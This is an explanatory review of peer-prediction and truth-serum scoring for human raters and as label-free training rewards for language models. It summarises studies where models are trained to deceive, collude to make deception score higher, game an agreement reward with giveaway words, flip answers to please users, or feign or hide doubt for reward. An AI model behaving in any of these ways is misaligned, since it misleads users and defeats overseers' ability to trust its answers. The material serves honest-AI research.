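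If developers assure raters that honest answers earn the most, that has to be true, because raters who do this work every day may find out if it isn't. Bayesian truth serum can't guarantee that it is, and Lehmann cites a study in which honest respondents did not earn the most. A developer who bases pay on random spot checks can give that assurance more safely.

### Forecasters scored against other forecasters

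The most encouraging result for payments without an answer key comes from a 2021 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, described in Lehmann's review. They randomly assigned 1,284 people on Prolific to three groups, each of which worked on ten forecasting tasks. The first group had no incentive for accuracy, the second earned more for forecasts close to the actual outcome, and the third earned more for forecasts close to those of "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions.

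Karger and colleagues found that people scored against superforecasters were significantly more accurate than people who were simply asked for their forecasts. They were slightly less accurate than people scored against outcomes, but not significantly so, and they spent as much time and consulted as many sources as that group. The researchers explained the scoring with examples and left out the exact formula. An instruction to predict what experts will say is much easier to understand than a logarithmic score.

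However, the participants were scored against the superforecasters rather than one another. The superforecasters had their own incentive to be accurate, so participants could treat their forecasts as a good substitute for the truth. For preference ratings, the closest equivalent would be a kind of spot check that pays raters for predicting a trusted panel's verdict. It would also penalize raters for reporting errors that the panel misses.

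### Honesty for raters who don't want the average

The serum experiments by Frank and colleagues gave a bonus to the top third of scorers. This rule is simple to explain, but the theorem covers only average scores, and a prize for rank can reward different behavior. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski et al., 2021) cites research showing that people who compete for rank typically want to report more extreme probabilities than they believe. Its example is a yearly contest to predict college basketball results.

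A pass mark can have the same effect. Suppose a developer checks one report and pays a bonus only if the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result is at most 0.02. A rater who is 70% sure can't earn the bonus by reporting 70%, because the squared gap is 0.09 even if the answer is right. Reporting 90% earns the bonus if the answer is right, which the rater thinks is 70% likely.

The rule described earlier for scoring whole rankings works even with a pass mark, because honest raters are at least as likely as dishonest ones to earn at least any given amount, provided their peers are honest. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) calls such rules stochastically dominant truthful. They make honesty the best choice for anyone who prefers more pay to less, including people who like to gamble. Most peer-prediction rules don't meet this stricter standard.

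In the smallest version of the multi-task rule, two raters judge the same two answers. Suppose half of all answers are correct and each rater is right 85% of the time. If each answer serves once for the bonus and once for the penalty, an honest rater has a 28% chance of averaging 1 point, a 3% chance of averaging −1, and otherwise scores 0. A rater who says "correct" both times always scores 0. Honest raters score far higher on average, but if the platform drops anyone with a negative score, a rater who badly needs the work might prefer always saying "correct".

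The peer truth serum has the opposite problem. It pays the most for matching another rater on the rarest verdict, so a rater who cares only about the largest payment does best by always giving that verdict.

One remedy is to turn the score into a chance of winning a prize, as the binarized rule does. This meets the new standard but makes pay depend more on luck. If a rater's score is the share of 100 verdicts that match a peer's, replacing it with a single lottery ticket makes the signal of effort ten times weaker relative to the noise. Giving a separate ticket for each small batch of answers recovers some of the lost signal. Lottery tickets also confused many of the Pittsburgh students.

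The other remedy, enforced agreement, fixes in advance how often each verdict will count:

1. The developer decides that, of ten answers, five will count as "correct" and five as "wrong".
2. If a rater says "correct" seven times, the developer picks two of those verdicts at random and changes them to "wrong".
3. The rater earns a point for each verdict that matches the peer's.

Overusing the popular verdict no longer helps, because the developer will change the excess verdicts. If the peer is honest, lying can only swap verdicts that are likely to match the peer's for ones that aren't. In simulations based on people's labels for chemical compounds, this rule combined with a pass-mark bonus needed less money to produce a given level of effort than any other rule tested.

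The guarantee holds when there are two possible verdicts. With a third option, such as "unsure", honesty can still maximize the average score if the developer knows how raters' verdicts are related. But honesty may not be best for raters who care about something other than the average.

### Asking preference raters for probabilities

If a developer asks raters how likely an answer is to be right, their lean towards 50% will affect what the language model learns. Suppose raters move every probability a quarter of the way to 50%, so that they report 90% as 80% and 10% as 20%. If the developer scored the model's stated confidence against these reports, the model would learn to state the same figures. A user who accepts only answers with at least 85% confidence would then reject answers that are right 90% of the time. The model would also be overconfident in its worst answers, stating 20% confidence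 in those that are right 10% of the time.

Leaning toward 50% would also shrink the estimated gap between answers. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a rater's 90% confidence that people would prefer answer A implies a lead of 2.20 points for A, but if that rater reports 80%, the implied lead is only 1.39 points.

A developer can measure the lean by including some questions with known probabilities, like those about the urns. Danz and colleagues mention earlier research that used such questions to correct people's other reports. If every rater leaned by a quarter, the developer could multiply each report's distance from 50% by 4/3. But half of the Pittsburgh group without numbers never misreported, so correcting everyone this way would distort the most honest raters' reports.

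Preventing the lean is probably easier. Healy and Kagel recommend explaining the payment rule in the instructions, keeping it off the screen where people answer, and telling people that truthful answers maximize their expected earnings. The full details can still be available to anyone who wants them. Danz and colleagues offered them at the end to the group without numbers, and only one person in 60 asked to see them.

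They also recommend replacing the binarized rule with a list of choices, such as "Would you rather win $8 if this answer is right, or have a 70% chance of winning $8?" The list repeats the question with chances from 1% to 100%, and the point where raters switch to the lottery reveals their belief. One row, picked at random, determines the pay, so raters only choose the option they prefer in each row and never have to combine two chances. But a misreport costs half as much as under the binarized rule, or 4 cents instead of 8 for a 10-point error on an $8 prize. The closely related method that Banko-Ferran and colleagues tested was also less accurate than simply asking people what they believe.

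None of these experiments had people check a chatbot's claims, which takes far more work than reading a number off a screen. A rater who checks nothing can honestly report 50%, which earns a 75% chance of the prize under the binarized rule. If half of all answers are right and checking makes the rater 85% sure, that chance rises to about 87%. With an $8 prize, checking adds 98 cents per answer to the rater's expected pay if the developer scores every report, but only about 5 cents if the developer scores one in twenty. In the second case, a rater who would want at least 10 cents for the work would do better to skip it and honestly report 50%, and the developer would learn nothing from that report.

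## Can peer scores teach a model to say it does not know?

Developers could apply peer prediction to language models themselves, without human raters or an answer key. Several models, or several copies of one model, answer the same question, and each gets a reward that depends on the others' answers. Researchers tried several versions in 2025 and 2026, and some made models more truthful. But these versions mostly rewarded models for choosing the right answer, even though the honest reply to many questions is "I don't know".

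### What an abstention earns

A common peer score compares how likely the peer's report is with and without the report being scored:

score = ln[Pr(peer's report, given this report) / Pr(peer's report)]

If "I don't know" does not help predict what the peer will say, the two probabilities are equal and the score is ln 1, or 0.

An honest guess scores at least as well on average as saying "I don't know". Suppose the answer to a question is equally likely to be yes or no, and the peer is right 80% of the time. A model that is 60% sure of its guess will match the peer 56% of the time (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2). It scores ln(0.56/0.50) for a match and ln(0.44/0.50) for a mismatch, so its average score is about 0.007.

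| Model's chance of being right | Chance of matching the peer | Average score for guessing | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 56% | 0.007 | 0 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.046 | 0 |
| 90% | 74% | 0.120 | 0 |

The average score for guessing is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is never negative. Any guess that is better than chance therefore scores higher on average than abstaining, so the confidence threshold for answering is 50% here. A developer who checks answers and penalizes errors, as in *Honesty over Accuracy*, can choose a higher threshold. With peer scores, the developer could give abstaining a fixed positive score, but the threshold would then depend on the peer's accuracy. A score of 0.05 sets the threshold at 76% if the peer is right 80% of the time and at 67% if the peer is right 95% of the time. If the peer is right only 65% of the time, even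 a model that is certain of its answer scores higher on average by abstaining.

These figures assume the scoring distinguishes a 60% guess from a 90% guess, for example because the model states its confidence. If the model can say only "yes" or "no", every "yes" is scored like an average "yes". Suppose a model is 95% sure of half its answers and 55% sure of the rest. If it answers everything, a match earns 0.26 and a mismatch loses 0.36, so the answers it is 55% sure of lose about 0.03 each on average. The table shows the model's average score over all questions.

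| What the model does when it is 55% sure | Average score |
|---|---|
| Guesses and states its confidence | 0.078 |
| Says "I don't know" | 0.077 |
| Guesses without stating its confidence | 0.046 |

So peer scores don't have to reward bluffing, because when a model presents guesses as firm answers, all its firm answers become less informative and score lower. But a guess with honestly stated uncertainty still scores slightly higher than "I don't know", as it does under the Brier-based reward.

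### When doubt is shared

Abstaining can earn more than zero if the peers can also abstain and tend to do so on the same questions. Suppose easy and hard questions are equally common, and that each of two models is unsure about 10% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones. Each is then unsure 40% of the time overall. But when one is unsure, the question is probably hard, so the other has a 62.5% chance of being unsure as well. A model that admits its doubt earns on average

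0.625 × ln(0.625/0.40) + 0.375 × ln(0.375/0.60) = 0.10

If the model claims to be sure instead, the score treats the peer as having only a 25% chance of being unsure. The average becomes

0.625 × ln(0.25/0.40) + 0.375 × ln(0.75/0.60) = −0.21

A model that is sure also scores higher on average if it says so (0.05) than if it pretends to be unsure (−0.24). The same figures apply to human raters who can tick "unsure".

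However, this score rewards doubt that the peer shares. Suppose a model doesn't know a fact but can tell that the question is easy for others. The peer then has only a 10% chance of being unsure, so admitting doubt scores −0.38 on average and hiding it scores 0.15. Similarly, a model that knows the answer but can tell that the question is hard for others scores 0.17 by feigning doubt and −0.26 by saying it is sure. The theorems avoid this problem by assuming that a model has no information beyond what it reports. Using copies of one model as peers would help, because copies have mostly the same gaps in knowledge.

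The models could also swap the two words and score exactly as high as honest models, like raters who all reverse their verdicts. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proves that, for a large class of rules that don't rely on knowing participants' prior beliefs, honest reporting can never score strictly higher than all such relabelings. A model that starts out using the words normally is unlikely to end up swapping them by accident.

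The experiment closest to this kind of shared doubt is *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025). A model invented tasks it considered feasible or infeasible for itself, then judged each task eight times. The reward was the share of judgments that agreed with the majority, so six matching judgments out of eight earned 0.75. After 30 rounds, the researchers tested two small models on 500 answerable and 500 unanswerable questions. The F1 score, which combines the share of cases a model finds with the share of its claims that are right, rose from 56% to 63% for a Llama model and from 62% to 68% for a Qwen model.

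This reward has the same weakness as all rewards for plain agreement, since a model that always judges "infeasible" gets the maximum. The models did start to game it, learning that certain words made agreement more likely and writing tasks that were too simple or too complicated. Kale and Dhami then filtered out repetitive or garbled tasks and those with giveaway words such as "video". The gains are encouraging, but recognizing that a question has no answer is different from noticing that one doesn't know a particular fact.

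### Training on mutual predictability

The most extensive test of peer prediction as a training reward comes from Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. They used the logarithmic score above, with a small language model supplying the probabilities:

1. Two models, called the source and the target, answer the same question.
2. The predictor, a third model, reads three earlier questions with both models' answers, then the new question and the source's answer.
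3. The researchers calculate the probability that the predictor assigns to the target's exact answer, word for word.
4. They repeat the calculation without showing the predictor the source's answers.
5. The source's score is the logarithm of the first probability minus the logarithm of the second.

The models that answer the questions take turns as source and target, while the predictor remains separate. Each model's total is the sum of its scores as a source. If all the models are honest and the predictor's probabilities are accurate, the average score for each pair equals the mutual information between their answers, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. Distorting an answer can't add information, so no other equilibrium gives a higher average score. The proof assumes all the models share the same prior beliefs. A second theorem shows that honesty remains approximately an equilibrium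 when those beliefs differ, if there are enough models and predictors drawn from the same population.

For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions in 85 subjects, including mathematics, law and medicine. They removed any multiple-choice options and used the correct answers only to measure the results. Four copies of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters answered the questions, and one was instructed to deceive. The predictor had 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many.

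The researchers first damaged a model by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it with direct preference optimization on 120,000 pairs of answers, favoring the one with the higher peer score. This restored most of the accuracy the model had lost. Peer scores also worked better than a model judge's ratings for choosing the preferred answers, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

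Peer scores also worked better than judges when the model being scored was much larger than the one scoring it. When the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the judge did worse than random guessing at telling honest answers from deceptive ones. Peer scores still worked when the model was more than 100 times the scorer's size. Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparison to a juror who can't solve the case alone and relies heavily on the witness, so the witness's honesty matters more. They found the same pattern with the misleading question-answering model that Wen and colleagues had trained using human feedback.

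The advantage disappears with larger predictors. The correlation between peer scores and the correctness of individual answers was 0.19 with a half-billion-parameter predictor and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. For scores from a 7-billion-parameter judge, it was 0.24. A developer with a capable and trusted judge might therefore do better to use the judge's scores directly.

The correlation between average peer score and average accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. This is a serious problem for teaching abstention, because questions about obscure facts are among those on which models most need to admit ignorance.

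Collusion remains unsolved, since the theorems cover only a single model that deceives while the others are honest. In one test with four models and a 7-billion-parameter predictor, the scores favored honesty when one model was deceptive but favored deception when two or three were. With a much smaller predictor, the scores favored honesty overall in most comparisons, even when most models were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues call for more research on guarantees against groups of dishonest models.

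The experiments did not include "I don't know" as an answer or measure how often the models abstained. Caveats were also removed from the deceptive answers to eliminate any admission that the answers were false. The training therefore shows that peer scores can favor honest answers over confident lies, but not whether they favor an honest abstention over a sincere but poor guess.

### A truth serum as the reward

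In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used the Bayesian truth serum as a reward to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to adopt the user's opinion in place of the answer it would otherwise give. After a user had voiced an opinion, they sampled 64 replies from one model to the same true-or-false question. Each reply gave an answer and predicted what percentage of people would say "true". The serum then scored the replies against one another.

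Suppose a user insists that a false statement is true, and 70% of the replies agree. If every reply includes a prediction that 80% will say "true", the replies that agree get an information score of ln(0.70/0.80), or −0.13. Those that disagree get ln(0.30/0.20), or 0.41, so training pushes the model away from the user's opinion. But if every reply predicts an even split, agreeing scores 0.34 and disagreeing scores −0.51. The reward therefore discourages sycophancy only once the predictions are reasonably accurate. The researchers expected sycophancy to rise briefly early in training, and it did in four of five runs that used parts of this score.

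They trained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 800 questions and tested it on 100 others. To measure sycophancy, they asked each question with and without the user's opinion and counted how often the answer changed. The share of answers that changed fell from 23% to 4%. Accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%, while accuracy without pressure fell by 2 percentage points. A reward based on correct answers gave similar results.

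The researchers then tried three other peer-prediction rules. Two were versions of the robust Bayesian truth serum, one of which uses random assignment and keeps the group's total payment fixed. The third was the peer truth serum, which doesn't require predictions.

| Reward | Pays more for rarer answers | Change in flip rate | Change in accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian truth serum | Yes | −19 points | +13 points |
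| Robust Bayesian truth serum | No | +11 points | −13 points |
| Randomized robust version | No | 0 points | −5 points |
| Peer truth serum | Yes | −15 points | +14 points |

The robust versions failed, even though they have the stronger guarantee for small groups. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the deciding factor is "surprise", meaning that the reward for an answer rises as the answer becomes rarer. The training algorithm compares replies within a group, so an honest reply that disagrees with the user has to score higher than the sycophantic replies around it. A rule that rewards a reply for matching any peer does nothing to stop the group from drifting towards the user's view.

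The researchers also give two reasons to doubt the conjecture. First, the robust versions score each reply against only two others, which makes the reward much noisier, and that noise alone might explain why those versions failed. Second, when the researchers rewarded only the accuracy of the predictions, which doesn't depend on the answer, the flip rate still fell by 14 points, and they can't explain why. When they rewarded only the information score, the model ended up giving the same answer to nearly everything.

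The effect was also weaker on four other models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. With the same test instructions, their flip rates changed by between −9 and +3 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Some of these models flipped less often to begin with. Fine-tuning SmolLM3 on artificial examples with correct answers reduced flips slightly more than the serum did and used about an eightieth of the compute. The serum is therefore useful mainly to developers who have very few correct answers.

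In this setup, the program could read only "true" or "false" and penalized any other reply, including "I don't know". If a developer added abstention as a third answer, it would earn a positive information score while it was more common than the model predicted. For example, if 20% of replies abstained when the model had predicted 10%, each abstention would score ln 2, or 0.69. Most of that score would disappear as the predictions improved. If the model came to abstain on every question, and predicted that it would, every reply would score zero and training would not push it to start answering again.

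### Other rewards without an answer key

Peer scores can also guide models without retraining them. In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had three models, each with about 7 billion parameters, judge whether another model's answers were correct. The method adjusts the probabilities of each model's verdicts over ten rounds, then takes a majority vote.

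Its score is based on how often two models' verdicts agree and disagree. Suppose eight questions are split into two batches of four. The verdicts in each batch form a two-by-two table of counts, and the score is the product of the two tables' determinants. A table's determinant is the number of times both models said "correct" multiplied by the number of times both said "incorrect", minus the product of the counts for the two kinds of disagreement. If the models agree on two correct and two incorrect answers in each batch, each determinant is 4 and the score is 16. If both say "correct" every time, the score is 0.

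Multiplying two determinants gives a stronger guarantee than the rules described earlier. If a peer reverses all its verdicts, both determinants change sign and the expected product stays the same, so honesty still scores at least as well on average as any other strategy. The guarantee requires that the questions be similar and that each model follow the same strategy on all of them.

The method raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 71% to 87% on ARC-Challenge, a science test, and from 51% to 71% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Much of the gain came from weaker models catching up with the strongest one. On GPQA, a very hard science test, accuracy rose from 9% to 23%. Random guessing among its four options would get 25% right, so "I don't know" was the sensible reply to most of those questions, but the form didn't allow it.

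Developers have also trained a much larger model on its own consistent judgments. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes an algorithm that searches for a set of labels that don't contradict one another, where the model can predict each label from the others. The researchers used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels, and it performed about as well as one trained with human labels. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) suggests that such methods work because they favor behavior that is jointly likely under the model as it was before this training, which is the best available summary of a vast amount of text. This may work well for judgments the early model already makes correctly, but a mistake it makes consistently will also look coherent.

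*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) uses a simpler reward, which scores an answer by how likely its words are according to a separate model. In comparisons rated by a model judge, the trained models beat their untrained versions 52.5% to 71.4% of the time. This reward omits the subtraction that peer prediction uses, so a stock phrase that seems likely after any question, perhaps including "I don't know", might score well. A model that learned to give that answer to every question would be no more honest about what it knows.

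### When the models share a mistake

A peer score can reward a model for honestly reporting a false belief. Suppose copies of a model share a misconception about a yes-or-no question, and 80% of them give the wrong answer. Suppose the predictor initially gives "yes" and "no" equal probability, and puts the chance that any two copies agree at 80%. A copy that gives the wrong answer then scores 0.19 on average, while one that says "I don't know" scores 0 and one that gives the right answer averages −0.64. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that their reward has the same limit, since it pushes a model towards its own beliefs and would preserve any errors in them.

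Different models share mistakes too. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) asked five open models from three families questions about common sense, facts, expert knowledge and future events. Each model answered each question 25 times, for a total of 125 votes per question. The researchers combined the votes in five ways, such as by simple majority and by stated confidence, but none was consistently more accurate than a single answer. The models also predicted one another's answers much better than they predicted which answers were right.

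One of the five methods is closely related to the Bayesian truth serum. It picks whichever answer is more popular than the voters predicted, on the theory that informed people know most others will be wrong. On 35 expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam, picking the opposite answer was right 80% of the time. That test's creators kept questions that leading models got wrong, so it probably exaggerates how often models make the same mistake. On the other question sets, the opposite answer was right about as often as chance.

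In the most telling experiment, models had to choose A, B, C or D for each of 10,000 random strings of characters, which have no right answer. Some pairs of models reached an agreement of 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each model chose the four letters equally often, such a pair would match on 51% of the strings, compared with 25% by chance. The simple multi-task rule would then give each model 0.26 points per string, slightly more than it gives each of two honest raters who are right 85% of the time on yes-or-no questions. The rule would therefore reward the models well for choosing, when the only honest reply is that a random string gives no reason to choose.

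This undermines an assumption behind the determinant score, that models' mistakes are independent once the correct answer is fixed. Chen and colleagues consider the assumption natural because the models run separately, but models that don't communicate can still share errors learned from similar training data. Agreement may become even less reliable when models do communicate. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) found that some small models become confident in false claims after exchanging views.

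Agreement between different models can still help on some questions. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used it to choose among 12 answers from one strong model. On every test that wasn't already nearly solved, this method beat both a majority vote among the model's own answers and a single model acting as checker. The researchers attribute this to the models making different mistakes, and they also measured a minimum error rate caused by the mistakes the models share.

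Question format may explain part of the conflict. Models that get a yes-or-no question wrong must all give the same wrong answer, whereas on a hard math problem they can give different ones. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that the most common wrong answer made up 20% to 63% of each model's errors, compared with 65% to 87% on the easier MATH problems. Qiu and colleagues' strong results in mathematics and poor results in general knowledge fit the same pattern. Peer scores may therefore work best in mathematics, where developers can often check the answers without them.

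A developer could also use other models' answers to decide when a model should abstain, without rewarding agreement in training. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest using models' predictions about one another to flag risky questions, so that the system looks for evidence or declines to answer. Disagreement between models is a reason for doubt, but comparing their answers does not reveal mistakes they share, so agreement is a poor reason for confidence. On 53% of the MATH questions that several models got wrong, those models gave the same wrong answer.
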